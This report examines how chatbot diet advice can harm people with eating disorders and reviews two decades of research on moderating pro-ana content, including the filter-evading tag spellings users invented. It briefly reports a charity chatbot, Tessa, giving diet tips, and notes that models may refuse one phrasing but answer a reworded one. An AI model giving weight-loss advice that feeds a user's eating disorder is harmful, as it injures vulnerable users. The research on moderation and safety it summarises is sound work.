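# Eating disorder harms from chatbots and the lessons of moderating pro-ana content

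## Eating disorders, the communities that promote them, and the arrival of chatbots

Eating disorders are mental illnesses that disturb how people eat and how they think about food, weight and body shape, badly enough to damage their health or daily lives. Some people with these illnesses go online for treatment, others for company, and others for encouragement to stay ill. Researchers use the term "pro-eating-disorder content" for posts, sites or bots that present an eating disorder as a choice or a goal, or that encourage its behaviours. Pro-anorexia content is called "pro-ana".

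Web companies have been trying to remove pro-ana content since 2001. Chatbots such as ChatGPT arrived much later. A chatbot writes each answer for one user in private, so there is no public post for anyone to report, as there is on a social network. Chatterjee and Rascoe (2026), in *People ask AI chatbots for diet advice*, reported for the American broadcaster NPR that chatbots' advice could make users' eating disorders worse.

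### The illnesses

People with anorexia nervosa restrict their eating until their weight is unhealthily low. They fear gaining weight, judge themselves largely by their bodies, and often do not recognise how ill they are. People with bulimia nervosa repeatedly binge, meaning they eat an unusually large amount and feel they have lost control, and then try to avoid gaining weight from it. People with binge eating disorder also binge, and are markedly distressed by it, but do not regularly try to compensate. People with subclinical disordered eating have some of these behaviours or thoughts, but too rarely or too mildly for a diagnosis.

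Most people with eating disorders remain undetected and untreated, as Linardon (2026) notes in *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care*, so it is difficult to count them. *An Open Letter to the Prime Minister* (2026), written by clinicians, researchers and people affected by eating disorders, cites an estimate of at least 4 million people in the UK, or roughly 6% of the population. The letter is a plea for research funding, so the number gives only an order of magnitude. The letter also states that anorexia has the highest mortality rate of any psychiatric condition, while Linardon says more generally that eating disorders as a group have high mortality.

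Three features of these illnesses explain why ordinary diet advice, harmless to most people, can hurt someone who has one.

Anorexia is often ego-syntonic, meaning that the person experiences it as part of who they are and want to be rather than as a symptom. Unlike someone with panic attacks, who usually wants them to stop, a person with anorexia may take pride in controlling their eating and dread losing that control in treatment. Bulimia is more mixed, since a person may hate the binges but still want to lose weight. In either case, the person's stated goal may be part of the illness, and an adviser who helps them reach it would then be reinforcing the illness.

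Dieting advice and negative body image are also well-documented risk factors, according to *From Symptoms to Systems* (Winecoff and Klyman, 2025), a study based on interviews with 15 eating disorder experts. The usual explanation is that people diet because they are dissatisfied with their bodies, and strict food rules then leave them hungry and preoccupied with eating. Breaking a rule can set off a binge, and guilt about the binge leads to stricter rules. Most people who diet never develop an eating disorder, but for someone who has one or is close to it, weight loss advice feeds the preoccupation. In 2023, an eating disorder charity's chatbot, Tessa, gave out diet tips. One critic said its suggestions "might sound benign to the general listener" but fuel the disorder in someone who has one (Michigan Public, 2023).

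Many people with eating disorders are not underweight. Bulimia and binge eating disorder occur at every body size, and people with atypical anorexia restrict food and fear weight gain as others with anorexia do, but are not underweight. A review of research on young people, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, criticises the stereotype that eating disorders are illnesses of young white women with a particular body type. Professionals seem to be partly influenced by such assumptions too. Linardon describes a test in which clinicians responded to a written case of restrictive eating, with versions that gave the person a low, average or higher body weight. Depending on the version, clinicians recognised an eating disorder in only 16% to 47% of responses and recommended specialist treatment in 17% to 35%. Knowing that someone is not thin and wants to lose weight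 therefore gives an adviser very little basis for judging whether a diet is safe for them.

### Pro-eating-disorder communities

Gerrard (2018), in *Beyond the hashtag*, uses a definition from earlier research in which being "pro" an eating disorder means promoting it as a lifestyle and rejecting the medical picture of a passive patient with a disease. This stance closely fits an ego-syntonic illness because the community expresses and approves of what many members already feel.

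Members of these communities post about their days, eating, moods and goals. They also share thinspiration, meaning images or text meant to motivate extreme thinness. An analysis of thinspiration on mainstream platforms, summarised by Winecoff and Klyman, found mostly images of very thin and often sexualised women's bodies, commonly with tags that promoted restriction or weight loss. The sexualised posts tended to attract more engagement, which helped them spread beyond the communities that made them.

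People join these communities for more than this material. Eating disorders carry a stigma, and many people hide them from family and friends. Gerrard argues that the communities are valuable as places of support where members mostly avoid that stigma, and that people with eating disorders often turn to social media to escape the scrutiny of doctors and the press. She also found it hard to say which spaces count as "pro", because pro-eating-disorder posts often appear alongside posts that favour recovery or take no side.

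In April 2026 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, surveyed 2,344 people with an eating disorder, 59% of them teenagers. NEDA's *Social Media, Eating Disorders, and Self-Harm Risk* (2026) reports how respondents said peers react to posts about extreme dieting, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. The most common reaction was to treat the post as normal (22%). Others discouraged the behaviour (18%), offered sources of support (16%) or ignored the post (11%). Open encouragement and reporting the post to the platform were both rare, at 5% each.

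NEDA's percentages do not support its conclusion that harmful or normalising responses clearly outweigh helpful ones. Normalising and encouragement add up to 27%, against 34% for discouragement and offers of support. The totals are about equal if ignored posts count as harmful and reports as helpful. There is a clearer difference between light and heavy users. Among those online for more than six hours a day, 30% said that peers normalised such posts, compared with 4% of those online for less than an hour. The survey was open to anyone, so it probably drew people with strong experiences, and it cannot show whether heavy use leads people to peers who normalise such posts or illness leads to both. One respondent wrote that social media had "kept me alive" and asked others to stop trying to silence people who are struggling.

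### How platforms responded

The first well-known removals came in 2001, when Yahoo, which then hosted many personal sites and discussion clubs, took down pro-ana pages after complaints. Early social networks such as MySpace and Xanga later faced the same problem. In those years, a company could deal with the content one site or club at a time, because each site had an address and an owner.

Public pressure grew again in February 2012, when a Huffington Post writer published an exposé of thinspiration blogs on Tumblr. The Atlantic and Jezebel soon joined the criticism and extended it to Pinterest and Instagram. By May 2012, Gerrard writes, all three platforms had announced plans to limit the content. Their rules prohibited accounts and posts that "glorify", "promote" or "encourage" eating disorders, without clearly defining any of these words. All three began to show a public service announcement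 to users who searched for certain tags. Instagram also introduced search bans, returning no results for some tags whether or not it had deleted the posts.

The companies had practical reasons to moderate by hashtag, the searchable label that users attach to their own posts. Software of the time was poor at identifying what a photograph showed, and a picture of a thin body might be thinspiration, a fitness advertisement or a holiday snapshot. Human moderators had only seconds to decide on each post. Hashtags settled the question with little effort, since users had already declared what their posts were about. But users controlled the hashtags, and many soon altered the spellings.

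### Two kinds of chatbot

The word "chatbot" covers two technologies that fail in different ways. A rule-based chatbot chooses among replies that people wrote in advance. The best-known early example is ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built in the 1960s. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (Diel, Weber and colleagues, 2026) explains that ELIZA picked out a keyword in what the user typed, such as "mother", and returned a stock question about it. Although the program understood nothing, users found it comforting, which surprised Weizenbaum.

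Eating disorder services still use rule-based chatbots. One example is JEM, which teaches users about body image and eating disorders. Sharp, Marini and colleagues evaluated it with real users in *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (2026). In an earlier commentary, *Perceived Barriers and Facilitators of Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Sharp explains that her team kept all its tools rule-based for safety, partly to avoid another Tessa. Clinicians can read every reply in a rule-based chatbot before release, but the chatbot cannot help when a user raises something its writers did not foresee. It can still pick a reply that is fine in general but wrong for that user.

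A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text and composes new replies word by word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on LLMs. Because their answers aren't written beforehand, they can respond to almost any question in the user's own terms, but nobody can check every answer in advance. Developers train these models further to be helpful and to follow instructions, which is what users want for most questions about food.

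To limit harm, developers also train models to refuse some requests, often with a reason and a suggestion of where to find help. Some companies add a separate program that checks the question or the draft answer and blocks it if it looks dangerous. Both safeguards differ from a search ban, which only checks whether a word is on a list. A model's refusal depends on the wording of the whole conversation, so a request that it declines in one phrasing may get through in another. In a partial refusal, the model warns the user but still gives the requested advice.

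Altered spelling is thus a smaller part of the problem with chatbots than it was with hashtags. A person with anorexia can ask for a diet plan in the same plain, correctly spelled sentence as someone whose doctor has advised them to lose weight.

### How many people ask

In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, one in five said they ever use chatbots to get diet and fitness information, the same share as for medical advice. The share was highest among adults under 30, at 30%, and lowest among those aged 65 and over, at 7%. Eating disorders typically begin in adolescence or young adulthood, so the adults most likely to ask chatbots about diet and fitness are also among those at greatest risk.

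A Gallup survey of more than 5,500 US adults in late 2025 found a similar pattern. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, reports that a quarter had used AI for health information. Among those who had done so in the previous 30 days, 59% had asked about nutrition or exercise, the most common topic, just ahead of physical symptoms. These surveys describe the general public and do not show how many of the people asking were ill.

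There is much less evidence about people with eating disorders. In the most cited study, a 2025 survey, Jake Linardon and colleagues at Deakin University in Australia questioned 116 clinicians and 155 community participants with eating disorder symptoms. Sharp reports that 59% of the clinicians had used AI in their practice, and 18% of the community participants had used it to learn about or manage their symptoms. Both groups named ChatGPT most often. Most respondents were undecided on whether AI would improve outcomes for people with eating disorders.

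Both figures have limitations. Sharp thinks the true share of clinicians is closer to 100%, because the software many of them use for appointments and billing already contains some AI. Burger and Ghosh (2025), in *All in the Name of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the survey defined AI vaguely and left participants to assume it meant LLMs. That matters less here, since LLMs are the kind of AI in question. The survey's age is a bigger problem. What appears to be its recruitment notice, NEDC's *Perspectives of artificial intelligence applications in the management of disordered eating*, gives project dates from October 2024 to January 2025, and chatbot use has grown a great deal since then.

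Better evidence now comes from a psychotherapy clinic at the university hospital in Essen, Germany. Between October 2025 and March 2026, Diel and colleagues asked new patients whether they had ever consulted an AI chatbot about mental health. Of the 812 who answered, 30% had. Among the 193 with an eating disorder, 75 (39%) had, compared with 27% of the other patients. Most of this gap reflects the younger age of chatbot users, and after the researchers adjusted for age, the remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance. The study therefore gives no good reason to think that an eating disorder itself makes people more likely to use chatbots, but it does show that use is already common among patients who have one. Of the 58 chatbot users with an eating disorder who answered a question about personal crises, 40 had turned to a chatbot during one, and 25 of those 40 had not found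 it helpful.

In the same study, Diel and colleagues invited users to describe their experiences. Of the 100 who did, four wrote of counting calories or planning weight loss, including one who was still using the chatbot to lose weight while ill with bulimia. Four people are too few to support an estimate, and the true number could well be higher because the survey opened with a question about mental health. Someone who asks for a meal plan but does not think of losing weight as part of an illness could have answered no.

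Clinicians may not hear about these conversations unless they ask. In a US survey of adolescents and young adults, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, 19% of respondents had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 63% of those had told nobody about it.

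## How banned words return in altered spellings

Many users evaded Instagram's 2012 search bans by changing a letter or two of a banned tag. Researchers call the altered spelling a lexical variant. Readers still recognise it, but a word filter misses it.

*Thyghgapp* (Chancellor, Pater and colleagues, 2016) was the first large-scale study of how banned words return in altered spellings. It used 2.5 million pro-eating-disorder posts that appeared on Instagram between 2011 and 2014. The title comes from one of these spellings, a variant of "thighgap".

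### The cycle on Instagram

Instagram banned searches for some tags, including "thighgap" and "thinspiration". It showed only a warning about graphic content for others, and users could still continue to the posts.

A tag soon becomes useless when nobody can search for it. Stevie Chancellor, who led the study, said in a 2016 Georgia Tech press release, "People pretty much stopped using the banned terms ..." One of her examples was "thynspiration", which differs from the banned word by one letter. Anyone who knew the old tag could understand the new one without explanation.

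A new spelling is useful only once other people search for it, and the habit of putting many tags on each post probably helped new spellings spread. Chancellor, Kalantidis and colleagues (2017) later collected 877,000 Tumblr posts for *Multimodal Classification of Moderated Online Pro-Eating Disorder Content* and found an average of nearly nine tags per post. Someone who finds such a post through a familiar tag also sees the unfamiliar ones next to it and can copy them. But a variant popular enough to be useful is also easy for the platform to notice. If the platform bans it too, users need a spelling that differs from both earlier ones. *Thyghgapp* reports that the spelling of variants did move further from the original over time.

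Because the researchers did not know in advance which variants users had invented, they started from known eating disorder tags, looked at which other tags appeared on the same posts, and added those that appeared often enough. They then traced each altered spelling back to the moderated tag it came from. The moderated tags had an average of about 40 variants each.

Posts from the communities using variants also drew 15 to 30% more participation and support, and their tags pointed more often to self-harm and emotional vulnerability. *Wired* covered the study under the headline "Instagram's pro-anorexia ban made the problem worse", and Georgia Tech made a similar claim in its press release.

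The study does not show that the bans caused the more severe content, and its authors did not claim that they did. Instagram banned each tag for everyone, which left no comparable group of users whose tags were unmoderated. The people who learned new spellings were probably the most committed members to begin with, and casual users may have left. In that case, the variant communities would look more active and more ill than the original ones even if the ban had not changed anyone. Posts under a banned tag are also hard for strangers to find and should therefore collect fewer likes, so part of the difference in engagement may only show that the ban was working as Instagram intended.

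Some odd spellings have causes other than evasion. Tumblr did not block any searches, but the researchers who collected posts there in 2015 and 2016 still included misspelt tags in their short starting list. One had two letters swapped and looks like a typing error. Another, an altered form of a thinspiration tag, had evidently become part of the community's normal vocabulary. According to the review *The romanticisation of mental health problems in adolescents and its implications* (2025), the Instagram study attributed variants partly to users' wish to keep their community together and partly to their feeling that the platform was targeting them for expressing themselves.

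The study does show that people kept using tags to find this content after the bans. Platforms still use search bans. TikTok told Michigan Public (2025) that it had blocked results for a popular tag linked to unhealthy weight loss, and it now directs people who search for the tag to an eating disorder charity. The campaign group Media Matters has found TikTok users altering words as Tumblr users did years earlier.

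### Matching words by their spelling

The simplest filter acts only on tags that exactly match a word on its banned list. "Thyghgapp" is not on the list, so it gets through. A moderator can add it, but the filter will still miss the next new spelling.

A filter can match banned words more loosely by using edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one word into another. The edit distance between "thighgap" and "thyghgapp" is 2, because a "y" replaces the "i" and an extra "p" is added at the end. A filter that blocks everything within two edits of a banned word would catch this variant even if no moderator had seen it before.

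Some innocent words are as close to banned terms as the altered spellings are. "Inspiration" is "thinspiration" without its first two letters, and "prana", a common yoga term for breath or life force, is one letter away from "proana".

| Moderated word | Compared with | Edit distance | What the second word is |
|---|---|---|---|
| thinspiration | thynspiration | 1 | Lexical variant |
| thighgap | thyghgapp | 2 | Lexical variant |
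| proana | prana | 1 | Yoga term |
| thinspiration | inspiration | 2 | Ordinary word |
| thinspiration | thinspo | 6 | Abbreviation |

No cutoff separates the variants in this table from the ordinary words. A filter that allows two edits blocks "inspiration". A filter that allows only one misses "thyghgapp" and still blocks the yoga term. Allowing more edits in longer words, a common refinement, makes matters worse here. Two edits are a quarter of the letters in "thighgap" but less than a sixth of those in "thinspiration", so a proportional rule strict enough to allow "inspiration" would also allow "thyghgapp".

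Engineers have better options than moving the cutoff. They can exempt dictionary words, so that "inspiration" is not flagged, or count a swap between similar-looking letters as a smaller change than the loss of a whole syllable. These methods help with misspellings but not with abbreviations such as "thinspo", which any member of the community can read although it is six letters shorter than the full word. They also fail when the term is already an ordinary word. "Ana", the communities' short form for anorexia, is also a common first name, and the two uses cannot be distinguished by spelling.

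### Communities that do without tags

Some users stopped relying on hashtags altogether. Most earlier research had collected posts by searching for hashtags and would have missed anyone who did not use them, so Gerrard set out to find these users.

Instagram's search bans covered tags but not people. She searched for accounts with well-known pro-eating-disorder terms in their names or biographies and found 96 accounts, 74 of them public. On Tumblr, she followed topics related to eating disorders and collected 50 of the blogs the site then recommended. Of the 2,612 posts she analysed from both platforms, only 779 (30%) had hashtags.

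This figure does not measure how common untagged posts are among people with eating disorders generally, because Gerrard looked for accounts she could recognise without tags, which favoured untagged posts. It is also unclear how far moderation explains the missing tags, as she suggests it does. Tags appeared on 35% of the Instagram posts but only 22% of the Tumblr posts, although only Instagram blocked searches. If search bans were the main reason for dropping tags, we would expect tags to be less common on Instagram. However, Tumblr did have rules against the content, and users there may have feared losing their blogs.

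Members also recognised each other by usernames and by the short biography at the top of a profile, which on Instagram stays visible even when the account is private. Many biographies recorded the user's progress in losing weight, in a shorthand that fitness and nutrition accounts also use. Only the numbers distinguished the dangerous cases, and a moderator with a few seconds per post is unlikely to work out what they mean. Images were recognisable too, often black and white or washed out like fashion photographs. Gerrard writes that she took a long time to learn these signals and could still have misread some of them.

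Other users wrote in their biographies that they were "not pro-anything" or had made the account only for themselves. Gerrard calls these phrases "disclaimers of denial" and thinks users partly meant them to reassure moderators. The disclaimers may also have been sincere. Anorexia carries a stigma even among people who look at thinspiration, and a person can be ill and post about it without wanting to recruit anyone. A moderator can't tell from the wording whether a disclaimer is sincere.

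The platforms also helped people find the content. Gerrard used new accounts, posted nothing, and did not follow or like other users. After she browsed related boards on Pinterest, the site suggested further searches, some about suicide, and emailed her almost daily with more images and a user to follow. When she saved posts on Instagram, its Explore page began to offer similar ones. On Tumblr, she followed the topic of bulimia and received an automatic message that "all the best things about bulimia" would appear on her dashboard. The message appeared directly beneath Tumblr's public service announcement offering help.

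This evidence comes from one researcher with a handful of accounts, who had first shown the sites an interest in the subject. It shows that someone could get a steady supply of such posts without typing a banned word in any spelling, but not that the platforms pushed them at people who had never looked for them. Gerrard concludes that hashtag moderation may protect curious newcomers, who still rely on search, but does little about people already inside the community.

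### Detecting posts by their meaning

Software can learn to classify posts from examples that people have already sorted, without a list of banned words. It works out which combinations of features are typical of each group. Chancellor, Lin and De Choudhury (2016), in *This Post Will Just Get Taken Down*, tried this on 62,000 Instagram posts, some of which were no longer public. Their model predicted whether a post had been removed with 69% accuracy, using only hashtags and captions, according to Fardouly, Crosby and Sukunesan (2022), in *Potential benefits and limitations of machine learning*. The removed posts were associated with a higher risk of self-harm and suicide, which suggests that removal was not arbitrary. But a model trained on past removals also learns the platform's mistakes, such as leaving up any harmful posts that nobody reported.

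The 2017 Tumblr study avoided some of this by training its model on expert judgements. Three of its authors who had researched pro-eating-disorder communities agreed on written criteria, and raters then sorted nearly 6,000 posts into clear violations, difficult but acceptable cases, and posts that plainly broke no rule. The raters looked at the whole post, including its image, tags, caption and username, but the model used only the images and tags.

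The program places each tag in an abstract space according to which other tags appear alongside it, so tags that are used together end up near each other however they are spelt. The five nearest neighbours of "anorexia" included misspelt forms of three related words, although the program was given no information linking them. Another of the five was "okay", so this method also picks up innocent words, though not for the same reason as edit distance.

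The program also can't place a tag until the tag has appeared many times. Its dictionary held only the 40,000 most common of the almost 300,000 different tags in the posts. A spelling invented last week would probably be missing, and the program would ignore it until enough people had used it and someone had retrained the model. The cycle therefore continues, although each variant stops working for users sooner.

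Chancellor and colleagues tested the finished Tumblr model on 569 posts that the site's moderators had removed and 4,090 that the researchers classed as acceptable. The model flagged 85% of the removed posts, or about 480, but it also flagged roughly 450 of the acceptable ones. Moderators had therefore removed only 52% of the posts it flagged.

The study reports that the model was 89% accurate overall, but this figure is almost meaningless because so many of the test posts were acceptable that a program that never flagged anything would have scored 88%. Accuracy depends on the mix of posts as well as the software, so Fardouly and colleagues' comparison doesn't show that this model was much better than the Instagram one, which scored 69%.

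The mix of acceptable and violating posts matters even more in practice. If one in a hundred posts on a platform broke the rules, and the model made errors at the same rates as in the test, it would flag about 13 acceptable posts for each violation it caught. That could be tolerable if human moderators checked every flag, which is the main use the researchers propose, though the moderators would have to look at much more distressing material. For automatic deletion, the researchers suggest that designers might prefer a stricter setting that flags fewer harmless posts but misses more harmful ones. Even human review does not prevent every mistake, and Meta has acknowledged wrongly removing posts that raised awareness of eating disorders.

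Two errors suggest that the Tumblr model had come to rely on the same visual style that Gerrard learned to recognise. Most of the harmful pictures in its training data were black and white and did not show a face, a style that users can change as easily as a spelling. The model was 99% confident that moderators should remove a black-and-white photograph of a slim person's midsection, tagged as pro-ana and thinspiration, although the person appeared to be a healthy weight and Tumblr had left the post up. It could not read words inside an image, and it passed a colour photograph of someone's face and whole body with a message encouraging starvation written across it.

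An image alone often does not show whether a post promotes eating disorders. In a separate essay, *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018), Gerrard discusses a picture of a slender woman that Pinterest gave as an example of acceptable content because it focused on nutrition and fitness. That focus came from a slogan printed over the picture, and Gerrard points out that without the slogan, the same body could pass as thinspiration.

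Some later detectors used only images. *RevealED* (2022) collected pictures from Twitter and labelled each one according to the hashtag it came from. An ordinary selfie posted under a pro-eating-disorder tag therefore counted as harmful, while thinspiration posted without a tag never entered the training data. In pictures tagged as selfies, the model detected a rise in pro-eating-disorder content over five years, with a peak every summer. The summer peak may be real, but people also post more pictures of themselves in swimwear then, which a model trained on images of thin bodies might well flag.

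In *A Novel Site-Agnostic Multimodal Deep Learning Model to Identify Pro-Eating Disorder Content*, Feldman (2023) compared twelve models on labelled tweets, then ran a model combining text and images on posts from Tumblr and Reddit. Its results on those posts resembled those of earlier studies that had not used AI. The similarity is reassuring about broad trends but less so about individual posts, since errors in both directions can cancel out in a total.

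Language models of the kind that preceded today's chatbots have been better at sorting text because they process each word in the context of the words around it. They can distinguish a tweet about research on anorexia from one that promotes anorexia. The best known test is *Traditional Machine Learning Models and Bidirectional Encoder Representations From Transformer* (2022), by Benítez-Andrades and colleagues. Fardouly and colleagues report that its best model identified tweets promoting eating disorders with 89% accuracy and tweets by people who said they had an eating disorder with 83%. But the researchers had collected the tweets by searching for words related to eating disorders, so the test would not have included posts that avoided those words or spelled them in ways the researchers had not anticipated.

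Telling illness from recovery is harder than recognising that a post is about eating disorders, because people in both situations describe the same experiences in much the same words. In an earlier study of Tumblr by Munmun De Choudhury, also summarised in the review, a model separated pro-ana posts from pro-recovery ones with 81% accuracy, misclassifying about one in five. Most of these studies also judged people by their posts rather than by a clinical assessment, and many included only users who openly acknowledged an eating disorder. They are unlikely to represent well someone who writes "not pro-anything" and uses a picture to convey the rest.

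More recent research uses LLMs to study the language of whole communities. In *Characterizing Online Eating Disorder Communities with Large Language Models*, Chu, Karnati and colleagues (2024) argue that platforms make it easy for vulnerable people to find others like themselves, and that group dynamics help the communities grow. A related project, *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment* (2024), adapts a model to the way a particular online community writes and uses a clinical screening questionnaire for eating disorders in assessing it. Such a model is more likely to follow in-group language because it has learned from people who use it. However, it describes the community as a whole and does not determine whether a particular post should stay up.

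Current LLMs can usually recognise a misspelt word from its context, so altered spelling alone should be much less of an obstacle to a platform that uses them than it was to Instagram's filters in 2012. Ambiguous posts are still hard to interpret, even for a very capable model. A photograph of a thin person with no caption, for example, contains little information about its meaning, which may depend on who posted it and why.

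## What bans and recommendation systems do to the spread of the content

A platform that has identified harmful posts can respond in several ways, and news reports tend to call all of them bans. Each response affects committed members of a community differently from newcomers.

A search ban leaves the posts where they are. As Gerrard concluded, it may protect newcomers, but it does little about committed members.

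Deleting a post removes it for everyone, including people who would have come across it in a feed. But moderators have to find each post first, and committed members can upload the same picture again the next day.

Closing a whole community does more than removing posts. When Reddit closes a subreddit, a forum moderated by volunteers, the members lose each other as well as the posts. Committed members lose the most, so they have the strongest reason to look for another place to meet. Newcomers lose an easy way to find the community.

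Finally, a platform can stop recommending content without deleting it. Committed members may hardly notice, because they can still search for the posts. The change mainly helps people who never searched for the content and members who are trying to stop looking at it.

### Do bans push communities inwards?

*Online networks of eating-disorder websites* (Casilli, Pailler and Tubaro, 2013) argues that censorship makes pro-ana communities more closed without making them smaller. Governments were considering bans at the time. *“Pro” ana?* (Tubaro, 2014) describes attempts to introduce restrictive laws in France and the UK in 2008 and 2009, and a 2014 Italian proposal to jail or fine people who create pro-ana sites.

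The team used a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page, to map French-language blogs, forums and web pages about anorexia and bulimia in March 2010 and again in March 2012. Each point on their map is a site and each line is a link, so the map shows how a visitor could click from one site to another.

The crawler found 559 sites in 2010. By 2012, 263 of them had disappeared and 297 new ones had appeared, bringing the total to 593. The 296 surviving sites had more links than other sites and often acted as brokers, connecting sites that would otherwise have had no connection. But they did this only inside their own cluster, and by 2012 fewer of them connected one cluster to another.

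Casilli and colleagues concluded that bloggers had prepared for restrictions by withdrawing into dense, separate groups. In their view, this was bad for public health. A charity could have asked the bloggers in the middle of the 2010 map to pass a message to the others, but by 2012 the middle was almost empty.

Casilli compared the effect of censorship to squeezing a tube of toothpaste in an earlier blog post, *Banning pro-ana websites?*. Researchers call this effect displacement, meaning that users or content move to another tag, group or platform after a ban.

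The maps show that the network survived two years of pressure without shrinking. They are much weaker evidence that censorship changed its shape, because the researchers did not measure the effect of any particular ban. Their article opens with the bans that Tumblr and Pinterest announced in February and March 2012, but they made their second map that same March, too early for those bans to have had much effect. They also had no comparison network, such as French cooking blogs, so it is unclear whether losing about half the sites in two years was unusual. The crawler also worked less well on social networks, so if the more sociable bloggers had moved to Facebook, the middle of the map would have emptied without any censorship.

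The surviving sites might be better connected only because they are older and have had more time to collect links. Many of them also had names that openly declared a pro-eating-disorder stance, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were hiding from censors.

The toothpaste comparison also assumes that the community stays the same size. Casilli and colleagues counted sites rather than people, so they could not tell who had moved and who had left. Some of the 297 new sites may have belonged to bloggers who had lost their old ones, and some of the 263 missing sites to people who had recovered or lost interest. If a ban mostly discourages people with a passing interest, the remaining community will be both smaller and more closed. Fewer links between clusters would also make it harder for a curious teenager to come across the sites, a benefit the researchers' argument leaves out.

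### What happens when a forum closes

Reddit is a clearer before-and-after case because the date of the ban is known. In mid-November 2018, it closed r/proED, a forum with about 32,000 subscribers. Despite the name, members described it as a place for support. In a petition, *Bring back our Eating Disorder communities!*, users of two forums that Reddit had removed for "encouraging physical harm" wrote that they did not promote eating disorders.

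*Eating Disorders Subreddits* compares the text of r/proED with three other forums about eating disorders. In the three years before the closure, the researchers collected 45,193 posts from r/proED and 2,679 from the other three combined. Words such as "treatment" and "recovery" were much more typical of the other forums.

The researchers represented the average meaning of each post's words as 300 numbers, then plotted the posts so that similar ones were close together. Before the closure, posts from r/proED were clearly separate from the rest. Afterwards the separation disappeared, mainly because one of the other forums now contained similar posts. That forum eventually had more than 80,000 members.

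This looks like displacement, but another part of the analysis is less convincing. The researchers trained a program to distinguish r/proED posts from those from the other forums, then ran it on posts written after the closure. It mistook about 12% of posts from the most similar forum for r/proED posts, compared with 4% and 8% for the other two. However, it had also misclassified about 13% of its training posts, all written before the closure. Without each forum's error rate from that earlier period, the 12% does not show that the forum had changed.

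The researchers also tracked posts rather than people, so the similar posts may have come from former r/proED members or from new users who would have joined r/proED if it had still existed. If former members did move, it is unclear whether the move was harmful. They might have been better off in a forum with more discussion of treatment, and the researchers say they did not examine the posts closely enough to judge how harmful they were.

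Following individual accounts would answer some of these questions, and researchers have done this for other Reddit bans. *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* (2025) tracked users of two fringe men's forums, r/Braincels and r/MGTOW, and compared how many later joined a forum for people leaving that movement with an estimate of how many would have joined without the bans. The bans led only a few dozen more people than expected to join the recovery forum: 46 from r/Braincels, an increase of 95%, and 21 from r/MGTOW, an increase of 23%.

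Another Reddit study found a more dramatic effect. According to *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019), Chandrasekharan and colleagues found that after Reddit closed several hate forums in 2015, members who stayed on the site reduced their hate speech by at least 80%. The figure leaves out anyone who took their hate speech to another website. It may also be a poor guide to eating disorders, because people can stop posting insults when a site no longer tolerates them, but closing a forum doesn't end a member's anorexia.

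### Comparing platforms with different rules

Lerman, Chu and colleagues reached a more favourable view of moderation in *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024), which *EPJ Data Science* published in 2025. They compared eating disorder discussions on Twitter (now X), Reddit and TikTok. Twitter had the loosest moderation. TikTok blocked searches for some terms and offered mental health resources instead, while Reddit relied on volunteer moderators and had banned pro-eating-disorder forums in 2018.

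| Platform | Main data | Period | How the researchers looked for communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 2.6 million tweets from 557,000 users | October 2022 to March 2023 | Which users retweeted each other |
| Reddit | 178,272 posts and 218,139 comments from 46 forums | January 2019 to November 2023 | Which forums users mentioned in other forums |
| TikTok | 14,816 videos from 6,612 users | December 2016 to April 2023 | No network of users, only tags that appeared together |

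Researchers used a program to sort Twitter users into communities by who retweeted whom, then had GPT-4, an LLM, summarise 200 posts from each community. Four of the ten largest communities promoted eating disorders. Together they had about 85,000 users, or 15% of the total, but produced about 40% of the tweets. Their members mostly retweeted each other and had little contact with people discussing ordinary diets or body acceptance. Another large community criticised them and interacted with a wider range of users.

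Eating disorder forums on Reddit had many connections to forums about fitness, dieting and mental health. On TikTok, tags about eating disorders more often led to recovery content. On all three platforms, people tended to post about painful feelings and receive warmer replies. Lerman and colleagues concluded that weak moderation lets echo chambers form, and that good moderation can prevent this without destroying emotional support.

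To measure the toxicity mentioned in the title, the researchers used software that detects rude or abusive language, which is different from encouragement to starve. The community that criticised pro-ana accounts scored highly because its members swore at them. The evidence for harmful echo chambers therefore comes from the retweets and the summaries, not the toxicity scores.

The study cannot separate the effects of moderation from other differences between the platforms. Retweets connect people, while mentions on Reddit connect forums, so the two networks do not measure isolation in the same way. The researchers also chose many of the Reddit forums because they were closely connected to others already on their list, which would make Reddit look well connected whatever its rules. They collected TikTok videos by searching for keywords, but TikTok blocked some of those searches, which may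 have hidden harmful videos from the researchers as well as from users. They read only the videos' captions, so they could have missed harmful videos with harmless captions.

Displacement could produce the same pattern. If people left Reddit and TikTok for Twitter because Twitter was more lenient, the strict platforms would look healthier and Twitter worse, even if the total amount of pro-ana content had not changed. Lerman and colleagues did not compare any platform before and after a rule change, so they cannot rule this out. They also point out that they sampled what people posted, not what people saw. The two can be very different, especially on TikTok.

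### How a brief look becomes a stream

TikTok opens on the "For You" page, an endless series of videos that an algorithm picks for each user. According to *TikTok and Eating Disorders* (Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain, 2026), the system records deliberate actions such as likes and searches, as well as how long someone watches, whether they replay a video and how quickly they swipe away. It uses these signals to predict what will keep that person watching.

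When someone watches a video about a strict diet to the end, the recommendation system offers a few similar videos, and if they watch those too, it offers more. *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’*, a study based on interviews with young people, calls this pattern "View One, See More". The watch time is the same whether the viewer was tempted, curious or upset. The average video lasts about 30 seconds, so the system can record more than 100 reactions in an hour.

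People with eating disorders may be particularly vulnerable to recommendation systems that respond to attention. Preoccupation with food and bodies is part of the illness, so these systems will tend to show them more content about both, and they can find it hard to look away even when they are trying to recover.

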